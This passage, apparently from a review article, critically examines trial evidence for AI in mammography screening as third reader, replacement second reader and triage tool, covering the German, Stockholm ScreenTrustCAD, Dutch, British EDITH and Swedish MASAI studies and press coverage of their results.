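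A German study avoids that problem because the radiologists and the AI read the same women's mammograms. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women at six sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Every case that either radiologist flagged went to a consensus discussion, as did every case to which the AI gave its highest risk score, 10 out of 10.

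| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for consensus discussion | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

Only the AI had flagged those 10 women. Finding their cancers raised detection by 9.5%, although the data are compatible with an increase of about 5% to 17%. Each extra cancer required 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. That is still far less to review than the thousands of false marks per extra cancer under CAD.

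At the discussion, radiologists dismissed 712 of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to count interval cancers, so it is unknown how many of the 712 had a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologists could also see the AI's score during the discussion, which may have influenced whom they recalled.

A French study published in 2026 by Tourasse and colleagues seems to offer similar evidence, since its title describes the AI as a "safety-net reader" for mammograms that a radiologist has already passed. In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has passed. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the researchers ran AI on 55,589 of these, taken at six centres between 2015 and 2019. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the AI produced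 183 additional recalls, 12 of them for women who had cancer.

That account is puzzling because one of the 12 cancers was among the mammograms the AI had rated low-risk. An AI would not recall a woman it had rated low-risk, so the 183 recalls probably came from the human second readers, whose decisions were already on file. If so, the study shows that those readers would have missed one of the 12 cancers had they skipped the 77% of mammograms the AI rated low-risk. With so few cancers, the true share missed could be as high as 38%. This is evidence about removing human readings, and the journal's editorial on the study, by Yao and Chae (2026), is accordingly titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

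### Can an added reader only help?

The claim that an added reader can only help depends on when people see the AI's result. In the German study, both radiologists finished reading before anyone saw the AI's result, so two people still looked for any cancer the AI missed. They found all 13 cancers that the AI had scored below its threshold, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The separation was incomplete, however, because the radiologists learned the AI's scores for the cases at each discussion, which may have affected their later readings.

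Radiologists who see the AI's marks while reading no longer read the same way as they would alone. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if computer-aided detection had left it unmarked. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that should overrule it, suggest the same risk. A programme that adds AI in this way could miss cancers that its readers would have found alone, and a rise in total detection could hide the loss.

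Even an AI that does no harm to the human readings has a cost in recalls.

| What was added | Extra cancers | Recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|
| A human second reader, in the Dutch data on 99,013 screens | 82 | 7 or 8 |
| CAD, in Freer and Ulissey's early study | 8 | About 19 |
| CAD in practice, as estimated from Fenton's data | Too few to tell from chance | 157 |
| AI as third reader, in Lehnen and colleagues | 10 | 15 |

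The German AI led to about twice as many recalls per extra cancer found as a human second reader. Some increase is expected, because the cancers left after two readings are harder to find. Each programme can judge whether 15 recalls per extra cancer is acceptable, but the figure may not stay the same in use. With CAD, recalls per extra cancer were about eight times higher in ordinary practice than in the early study.

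Whether adding AI is worthwhile also depends on which kinds of cancer it finds. Nine of the 10 cancers that only the AI found in Germany were invasive, and all nine belonged to a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive group that Lehnen and colleagues call Luminal-A-like. The AI found 90% of the cancers in this group, and the average radiologist found 68%. They found about the same share of all other invasive cancers. The researchers raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Slow-growing cancers can still be harmful, though. Four of the nine were purely lobular, a type that is hard to see on a mammogram. The average radiologist found only half of the cancers of this type.

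The pattern was clearer with CAD. Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists using it detected more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) but no more invasive cancers. The detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ was 1.2 cases per 1,000 screens with CAD and 0.9 without it. If the extra cases had been dangerous ones caught early, interval cancers should have become rarer, but there was no sign that they did.

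Only a randomised trial can compare interval cancers with and without AI's help. The largest for this role is PRISM, in the United States. It began in October 2025 and is still recruiting towards a target of 400,000 participants, and its main results are due after March 2028, according to the registry details in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists in the AI group see a one-page AI report first when they open an examination, whereas the makers of CAD told radiologists to read the images before looking at its marks. PRISM will therefore test AI advice at the point where it is most likely to sway the reader.

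If PRISM divides its participants equally and its cancer detection rate is close to the 4.1 per 1,000 that Lehman and colleagues measured, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 14% in cancers found, roughly the gain in AI-STREAM. Interval cancers are rarer. At the American rate of about 0.7 per 1,000 in the year after a screen, each group would have about 140, so the trial could reliably detect only a change of about a third in their number.

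## What must be shown when AI replaces one of two readers?

If an AI added to two human readers turns out to be useless, the programme still has both people, but if the AI has replaced one of them, only one effective reader is left. A second-reader AI therefore has to make up for the missing person's share of the cancers, about 12% in the Dutch data, without sending many more healthy women for tests.

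Researchers were testing this idea well before modern AI. In 2008 Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published a British trial of 31,057 women that compared double reading with a single reader using CAD. For most of the women, the trial used both methods on the same mammogram. Together the two methods found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198, so each missed almost 30 that the other caught. The single reader with CAD also recalled more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. England kept its second reader, and the American experience with CAD gave it little reason to reconsider.

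A reader could dismiss a CAD mark, but the decision of a modern second-reader AI counts alongside the human reader's. When the two disagree, other people have to settle the case, so a study of this role has to include those people.

### Three readers for every mammogram

Dembrower and colleagues ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, with 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who came for screening between April 2021 and June 2022. Two of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists and Lunit's AI product, Insight MMG, read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, who were not always the two who had read it.

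To work out what one radiologist plus AI would have found, the researchers counted only the women whom the first radiologist or the AI had flagged, and looked up what had happened to them.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone | Two radiologists plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations read as abnormal | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
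| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI found 11 (4%) more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 73 fewer women. The data are compatible with a gain of between zero and 9%. The net gain consisted of five invasive cancers, too few to distinguish from chance, and six cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 15% reduction in cancers detected. Dembrower and colleagues took this figure from an earlier study in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. They seem to have reasoned that programmes already accept differences of that size between radiologists. But in a pair, the other reader catches some of the cancers a weak reader misses, so a 15% gap between individuals lowers the pair's sensitivity by less than 15%.

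A 15% loss is also more than a human second reader contributes in the Dutch data. Dropping the second reader without a replacement would still have found 616 of 698 cancers, or 88%. With that many cancers, the confidence interval would run from about 86% to 91%, which is within the 15% margin, so having no second reader would have passed as "non-inferior". The wide margin did not affect the conclusion in Stockholm, because even the bottom of the confidence interval showed no loss, but a trial that passed only because its margin was that wide would have proved very little.

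The table shows that the two radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers. The first radiologist and the AI found 261 of these, so only the second radiologist caught the other eight. Only the AI caught 19. Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore means missing eight cancers and finding 19 others.

The result comes from one hospital, one make of X-ray machine and experienced radiologists. The researchers chose the AI because it had done best in a comparison of three products. They excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. The AI that Warren and colleagues tested could not handle 8.7% of examinations, for reasons that included implants and a non-standard number of images. A programme that replaces its second reader with AI still needs two people to read those examinations.

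### The discussion removed the extra false alarms

The same subtraction works for flags and recalls.

| | Flagged only by the second radiologist | Flagged only by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,030 | 1,898 |
| Women recalled | 160 | 87 |
| Cancers found | 8 | 19 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI removes the cases that only that radiologist would have flagged and adds those that only the AI flags. The AI sent almost twice as many such cases to discussion, but only about half as many of them ended in a recall. If every abnormal reading had led directly to a recall, one radiologist plus AI would have recalled 868 more women than two radiologists, instead of 73 fewer. The favourable result therefore depends on two more radiologists dismissing 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. A service whose discussion dismissed fewer of these cases, or that had no discussion, could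 not expect the same recall rate.

Those two radiologists could also know that two colleagues had found nothing, whereas with AI as the second reader only one would have read the images. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the two radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags, and that the trial therefore probably underestimates how many cancers the AI would help to find. It may underestimate recalls for the same reason, so some of the fall in recalls could be due to the radiologist whom the AI would replace.

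### Did the radiologists distrust the AI?

In a later analysis in the journal *Radiology*, the ScreenTrustCAD team compared how the discussion handled flags from different readers. AuntMinnie reports the results in *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
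| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

When both radiologists flagged a mammogram that the AI had passed, more than half of the women were recalled after discussion, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, fewer than one in 20 women were recalled, and more than one in five of those recalled had cancer. About 1 in 100 of the flags raised only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 200 of those raised by only one radiologist, even though a far smaller share of the AI's flags led to a recall.

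The research team suggests that radiologists relied less on a flag from software than on one from a colleague, and that this may hide some of the AI's benefit. If so, there were probably more cancers among the 1,811 women whom only the AI had flagged and who were dismissed after discussion. But the researchers also say that these mammograms may simply have contained signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

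The high share of cancers among recalled women doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose most of the AI's lone flags were harmless marks that readers could rule out immediately from an older mammogram, and a few showed a clear tumour once someone pointed to it. Readers who discussed the flags fairly would then recall very few women, and a high share of those women would have cancer. To detect distrust, researchers would need to know how often cancer was present in the women who were nearly recalled. Follow-up can help, and the team plans to check how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later had an interval cancer.

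The GEMINI study offers some support for the innocent explanation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI sent 1,345 additional cases for review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), and 11 of the 55 (20%) had cancer. Both percentages are very close to Stockholm's. But 20% was also about the usual share of recalled women at that centre who had cancer (21.9%), so there is no sign that the reviewers demanded more evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI than one flagged by a colleague. They dismissed over half of the cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms.

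Warren and colleagues had more than three years of follow-up, so they could count the mistakes. Their arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original service had found 13 of these cancers at the screen being studied. Another 28 appeared before the next screen, and the remaining 52 were found at that next screen. But the arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had wrongly recommended recall.

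Distrust seems to have been at most part of the reason the 93 cases were overruled. About three quarters of the women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI group. The AI does not analyse earlier images, so an arbitrator who saw no change since the last mammogram had a reason to dismiss its mark. Of the 84 cancers with a recorded location, the AI had marked only the right place in 24, and the right place along with wrong ones in another 20. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that fewer false marks, the use of earlier images and better explanations of what the AI has detected might prevent some of these cancers from being dismissed.

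### Arbitration is hard to simulate

The Warren study also shows how unstable arbitration is. The original service had found 352 cancers at that screen. When new arbitrators reviewed the human readers' cases, they kept only about 326 of these cancers and dismissed about 26 women whom the service had recalled and diagnosed. With AI as the second reader, they kept about 325. Comparing the AI group with the service's historical results would have suggested that using AI lost 8% of the cancers, but the difference was only about one cancer when the human readings went through the same new arbitration.

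Simulations that use a rule in place of human arbitrators can overstate the benefit of AI. Kelly and colleagues ran the same version of Google's software on records from five British services. In their simulation, replacing the second reader with AI raised cancer detection by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference well within chance. The two studies drew on different women, but people's reluctance to act on the AI's early flags probably explains much of the gap.

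The increase in arbitrations also depends on local rules. At one of Warren's two centres, which sent only disagreements to arbitration, AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142%. At the other, which already sent every case that either reader had flagged, the number rose by 22%. After arbitration, the two centres had similar sensitivity and specificity.

The largest theoretical gain in the Netherlands comes from a simulation without arbitration. In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran the AI product Transpara on 42,236 mammograms from the Dutch programme and followed the women for four years.

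| | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms recalled | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Cancers the programme found at that screen | 291 | 282 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screen | – | 29 |
| Cancers found later | – | 38 |

The researchers put the gain in sensitivity at 8.4%. It comes entirely from the 67 cancers in the last two rows, because the new arrangement missed nine of the cancers that the two readers had found. It also required 868 more recalls. AI happened to produce the same number of extra abnormal readings in Stockholm, but the discussion there removed all of them and more. Van Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that their arrangement would need effective arbitration.

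Arbitrators would probably also dismiss many of the 67. In Warren's study, one reader plus AI flagged about a third of the later cancers, and arbitrators upheld about a quarter of those flags. At the same rate, the Dutch programme would keep about 17 of its 67. Subtracting the nine lost cancers would leave a gain of eight, or 3%, before allowing for any of the 282 that arbitrators might also dismiss. This rough calculation combines results from two countries and two AI products, but it gives a figure close to the 4% in Stockholm.

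In Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, van Winkel says that when the AI raises a false alarm, the tumour often appears on a later scan, which overstates how common this is. One reader plus AI recalled 1,830 mammograms on which the screening programme had found no cancer at the time, and 67 of those women, about one in 27, had a cancer diagnosis within the four years. Some of the false alarms were the human reader's, so the AI's own record may be somewhat better, but most of its false alarms must not have been followed by a cancer diagnosis in that time.

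The study has better evidence that the 67 cancers mattered. When doctors eventually diagnosed the cancers that only the AI had flagged, they were larger on average, and more often invasive, than cancers found at screening. This suggests that many of them were not harmless, but it doesn't show that the AI picks out especially dangerous cancers, because any tumour left untreated for two years has time to grow.

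### "AI alone" had company

In ScreenTrustCAD's results for AI alone, the AI's flags led to the detection of 246 cancers, four fewer than two radiologists found, and to 47% fewer recalls. Dembrower and colleagues report this as non-inferior, which it was by their definition, but the comparison did not test AI as the sole reader.

The AI flagged 3,162 women, of whom 861 were recalled after the consensus discussion. If the AI had been the sole reader, with the same threshold and no discussion, it would have recalled all 3,162. That is 5.7% of the women screened, almost twice the rate for two radiologists. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review from 2012, gives 5% as the recommended upper limit for recall rates in Europe. With a higher threshold, the AI would recall fewer women but also miss some of the 246 cancers.

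Even a programme that kept the discussion but dropped both radiologists' readings could not count on these results, because participants in the discussion relied heavily on those readings. They recalled 61% of women (774 of 1,264) when at least one radiologist had agreed with the AI, but 4.6% when neither had. The first group contained 227 of the 246 cancers. Without the original readings, participants would have to review 3,162 flags without knowing which ones a colleague had found convincing. They might recall many more women or dismiss some of the 227 cancers, and the trial did not test which would happen.

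The column does show that an examination the AI passed was unlikely to contain a cancer that radiologists would find. The hospital recalled 855 women whom the AI had passed, and 23 of them had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues say that a programme should not consider AI-only reading unless it also has a way to take account of earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers.

### EDITH

The British trial EDITH is the first large chance to see what happens when AI replaces the second radiologist. The government announced it in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start that April. It did not start until November 2026, with Cambridgeshire the first of 30 planned sites. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026),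 written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports the position of the University of Cambridge, which leads the trial with the University of Warwick. Cambridge says the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present system. Fiona Gilbert, one of the trial's two leaders, also led the 2008 trial of CAD.

EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days to double reading, AI as second reader or AI triage. On days when AI is the second reader, one person reads each mammogram and the AI then checks for cancers that person may have missed. Disagreements go to arbitration. This design removes the main uncertainty in ScreenTrustCAD, because the arbitrators will know what one colleague and the AI found, as they would in routine use, and no second radiologist's reading can influence them.

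According to EDITH's ISRCTN registry entry, two human readers will examine any mammogram the AI cannot read, but the woman will still be counted in the group to which the trial assigned her. The results will therefore describe the whole service, not just the mammograms the AI can read. All women attending on a given day take part unless they opt out, so the trial should also avoid the bias of studying volunteers.

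EDITH's limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women is fairly strict. CAD added 5 per 1,000 in the 2008 trial, so it would have failed. For cancers, the registry defines a clinically meaningful difference as at least 1 per 1,000, a figure taken from Sweden's MASAI trial of triage, but it sets no non-inferiority margin.

That is an awkward choice for the second-reader role, where a programme mainly needs to know that it will not find fewer cancers. At England's rate of about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, a repeat of Stockholm's 4% gain would add about 0.4 per 1,000, well short of the target. EDITH could easily report no meaningful difference even if the AI did what a programme needs from a replacement.

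The size of the trial makes up for much of this. With 220,000 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection should extend about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 either way, or slightly more after allowing for similarities among women screened on the same day. If AI and the human second reader find equally many cancers, EDITH should be able to rule out a loss of more than about 6 or 7%. This is less than half of ScreenTrustCAD's margin and well below the 12% that the second reader adds in the Dutch data, so the trial should be able to distinguish a working AI from having no second reader.

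Interval cancers will provide a second check. Suppose the AI contributed nothing and the programme therefore missed about 1 more cancer per 1,000 women. If half of those cancers caused symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers would rise from about 3 to 3.5 per 1,000, an increase just about large enough for EDITH to detect.

The trial will provide less evidence about individual products. It assigns one AI tool at random to each centre, and the BBC reported that there would be five tools. If the women are divided equally among the tools, each product will have about 44,000 women in its second-reader group. The confidence interval for a single product would then extend more than 1 cancer per 1,000 either way, which is as large as the second reader's whole contribution. The researchers also plan to run the products on stored mammograms from the trial, which will give a fair comparison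 of their accuracy but not of how arbitrators would respond to each one.

The groups may also influence one another, since every centre uses all three arrangements. A reader who has learned what the AI notices may read differently when working without it. This would tend to make the groups look more alike, which could wrongly favour the AI if the trial ends up arguing that it is no worse. The researchers plan to record reader behaviour, including how long readers spend on the task and how long their batches are.

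The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028. Counting interval cancers among the last women recruited will take until late 2031, and by then the makers will probably have replaced the software versions the trial is testing.

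## What must be shown when AI decides how many people look?

Under triage, one person reads the mammograms that the AI scores low, and two people read the rest. An evaluation therefore has to show that the single reader misses few cancers that a second reader would have caught.

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, tested this role. The researchers published their main results in three papers between August 2023 and January 2026. The first two reported how many cancers screening found, and the third counted the interval cancers.

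### One reader for most women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The four screening sites were Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg, in southwest Sweden. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group 52,872.

In the AI group, version 1.7 of Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists. In the control group, radiologists read the examinations without AI. The women would have noticed no difference, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, because the AI was used only after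 the X-rays.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than in the control group. Every woman had at least one reading, so at most 8,205 women (15%) can have had more than one. So for at least 85% of the women, only one radiologist read the mammogram.

MASAI therefore measured the net effect of two changes. Most mammograms had one reader instead of two, which could be expected to cause some cancers to be missed, but readers also saw the AI's marks, which could be expected to help them find others.

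### More cancers found

The first paper, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), was a safety analysis done before the trial had finished enrolling participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures for the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI. In both groups, 1.5% of women were recalled but did not have cancer. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant (p=0.052), so the researchers presented the result as evidence that detection had not fallen.

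With all the women included, the increase was clear. Hernström and colleagues estimated it at 29%, and the data are compatible with anything from 9% to 51%. Most of these women had already been in the safety analysis, so the second result extends the first but does not independently confirm it.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
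| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| Cancers still confined to the milk ducts (in situ) | 68 | 45 |

The two groups were almost the same size, so the counts can be compared directly. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and recalled 83 more women, or about one extra recall per extra cancer. The German programme that added AI as a third reader had 15 extra recalls per extra cancer. The comparison slightly favours MASAI, because AI support in that trial may also have led radiologists to dismiss some false alarms that two unaided readers would have acted on, but the trade-off is still very good.

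The kinds of cancer are fairly reassuring too. Most of the 53 extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Twenty-one of the 53 were outside the slow-growing luminal A group, whereas in Germany all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged belonged to a group similar to luminal A. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade, the type most likely to become invasive, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

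None of this shows that one reader is enough for the low-scoring examinations. Suppose the AI's marks helped radiologists find 100 slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, while single readers missed 20 fast-growing ones that a second reader would have caught. Detection would rise by 80, yet screening would be more dangerous. The 20 missed cancers would appear only in the count of interval cancers, which is why the researchers made that count the trial's primary outcome.

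### 82 interval cancers against 93

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group over the next two years, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The researchers had set the non-inferiority margin at 20%, so the upper end of that interval had to stay below 1.20. It did, and AI-supported screening was therefore no worse by the trial's standard. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The data rule out a rise that large, but they don't rule out 30 more per 100,000.

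The result depends on 175 women with interval cancers, out of more than 105,000 in the trial. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the usual approximation puts the upper limit at 1.21, and the trial would have failed to meet its 20% margin. This doesn't make the result wrong, since some results will fall close to any cut-off. But the margin was hard to meet with so few interval cancers. If the two ways of reading had been exactly equal, a trial with about 93 interval cancers in each group would have met it only about one time in four. MASAI met it because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers than the control group, and there were too few to tell whether the difference was due to the AI or to chance.

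### The 12% in the headlines

A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, and many reports presented that as the finding. AusDoc ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces the journal's press material and opens by crediting AI with a 12% lower rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years. Live Science went further, writing that AI had been shown to improve patients' outcomes for the first time.

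The trial did not establish any reduction. The p-value for the difference was 0.41, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. If ordinary double reading typically leaves 93 interval cancers in a group of this size, the data are compatible with anything from AI preventing about 33 of them to adding about 17. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) has the more accurate headline. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the 12% difference as nonsignificant but still concludes that the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading.

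Gommers and colleagues made more cautious claims in their paper than the press material did. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority" and that the results suggest a potential benefit. A trial would need about 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

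The reports also highlighted larger reductions in the more dangerous interval cancers, but these are based on even smaller counts. The ranges in the last three rows below use the same approximation as before, and Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

| Interval cancers | With AI | Double reading | Change | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 12% fewer | 35% fewer to 18% more |
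| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 16% fewer | 38% fewer to 14% more |
| Large (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 | 21% fewer | 48% fewer to 21% more |
| Not luminal A | 43 | 59 | 27% fewer | 51% fewer to 8% more |

The last row is the most encouraging, and the opposite of what we would expect if the AI were finding only harmless tumours. But it is one of several comparisons, and it too could be due to chance. Triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, account for a difference of 12 against 16.

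### Where did the other extra cancers come from?

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of women with cancer, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 65.

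This is partly because no reader could have caught most interval cancers any earlier. According to an estimate in the press material, 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted at the previous mammogram, or 19 to 28 of the control group's 93. Most of the 76 extra cancers therefore can't have been future interval cancers. Some were probably tumours that ordinary reading would have found at the next screen, and finding those earlier may allow gentler treatment. Others may have been overdiagnosed.

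The gap also affects how to interpret the trial's significant increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5% (p=0.031). Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Finding an extra cancer at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if that cancer was harmless. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the increase therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

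Sensitivity is a weak measure for in situ cancers. They seldom cause symptoms, so screening finds almost all of those that are diagnosed, and sensitivity can stay high however many are overdiagnosed. The published counts imply a sensitivity for in situ cancers of about 91% with AI and 92% without, although the AI group had about 50% more of them. For invasive cancers, sensitivity rose from about 71% without AI to 78% with it. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are the hardest to read, Hall reports a rise from 60% to 71.1% for all cancers combined.

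Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, which is easier to interpret. The extra detection did not come from recalling many more women without cancer.

The next round of screening could show how many of the extra cancers were found early. If all of them were, the next screen should find roughly 65 fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, a difference large enough to distinguish from chance. If many were overdiagnosed, the difference would be much smaller. Lång says the team will study later rounds with the same women. The comparison will be fair only if both groups have their next mammograms read in the same way, which may be difficult because many of the country's regions have already started using AI.

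### Was it the triage or the marks?

Interval cancers are the right outcome for this role, but the MASAI count combines the effects of triage with those of the marks. If the marks prevented 15 interval cancers and the missing second readings led to four more, the trial would show 11 fewer. That total is enough for a programme adopting the whole package, but one that wants to use triage without the marks, or with software whose marks are less helpful, needs to know each effect separately.

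Data from Norway allow a rough estimate of how many cancers would be missed without a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found. If the same was true in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers in the control group would have scored 9 or below. At the Norwegian rate, removing one of the two radiologists would mean missing 11 or 12% of these, or about four. The number could be twice as large if low-scoring cancers are harder to see. Some of the missed cancers would be found at the next screen instead of appearing between screens.

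Triage by itself may therefore have added between two and eight interval cancers to a group of 53,000 women. The difference between two groups of this size varies by about 13 by chance, so MASAI could not have detected such an increase even without marks to offset it. The estimate relies on another country's women and radiologists, but it suggests that triage is fairly safe because few of the cancers that people can see get a low score. The trial did not directly test this explanation.

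A more direct check would have a second radiologist read low-scoring mammograms that the first has passed, and count the cancers found. The French study by Tourasse and colleagues seems to have done something close to this. The 12 extra cancers it found are far too few to settle the question, but such a study doesn't need a control group or have to wait for interval cancers to appear.

The extra detection in MASAI must have come mainly from the information the AI gave the radiologists, since using fewer readers does not itself find more cancers. The marks are the obvious cause. Radiologists may also have searched more carefully when they knew an examination had the highest score, or read better because they had fewer mammograms to read. To separate these effects, a trial would need at least two more groups, one with triage but no marks and one with marks on every mammogram but two readers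 throughout. The second approach might find more cancers than MASAI did, though it would save no readings.

The Norwegian study found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would roughly halve the estimated loss from triage. The share of interval cancers that got a top score at the earlier screen stayed at about 45%. The update should therefore make it safer to drop the second reader, but it should not help find more of the cancers that people miss.

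### Would it work elsewhere?

MASAI took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the lack of data on race and ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, raises the same points in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and adds that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. He accepts the 12% reduction as a clinically relevant improvement, but the data do not support that conclusion.

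A radiologist's experience probably matters most for triage, because most women have no second reader to make up for a weak one. A less experienced radiologist might gain more from the AI's marks but also miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger.

Two American radiologists raise other reservations in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026). Amy Patel of the University of Kansas questions whether the results apply to the United States, where most radiologists read alone. Only the AI's marks could be used there, with the AI as an added reader. Stamatia Destounis, who chairs the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Commission, notes that no data exist yet on later screening rounds.

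Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh agrees that it is unclear whether the benefits will last, but she is less worried that the trial took place in a single country, because other studies have validated Transpara in diverse populations and on different machines. Those studies are a fair answer to doubts about the software's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of how other radiologists would respond to its marks. Berg also describes the trial as "replacing a human double reader", but the AI in MASAI had no independent say in whether to recall a woman.

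Gommers similarly says in the press material that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read every mammogram. Lång responds to the doubts about other settings by saying that programmes should introduce AI cautiously, with tested tools and continuous monitoring. In Lund University's announcement, though, she calls the bar for getting started "rather low", because in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems.

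Averaging MASAI with other trials does not easily fill the gaps either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI's detection result with those of ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a 13% increase, with a range from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers advise against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

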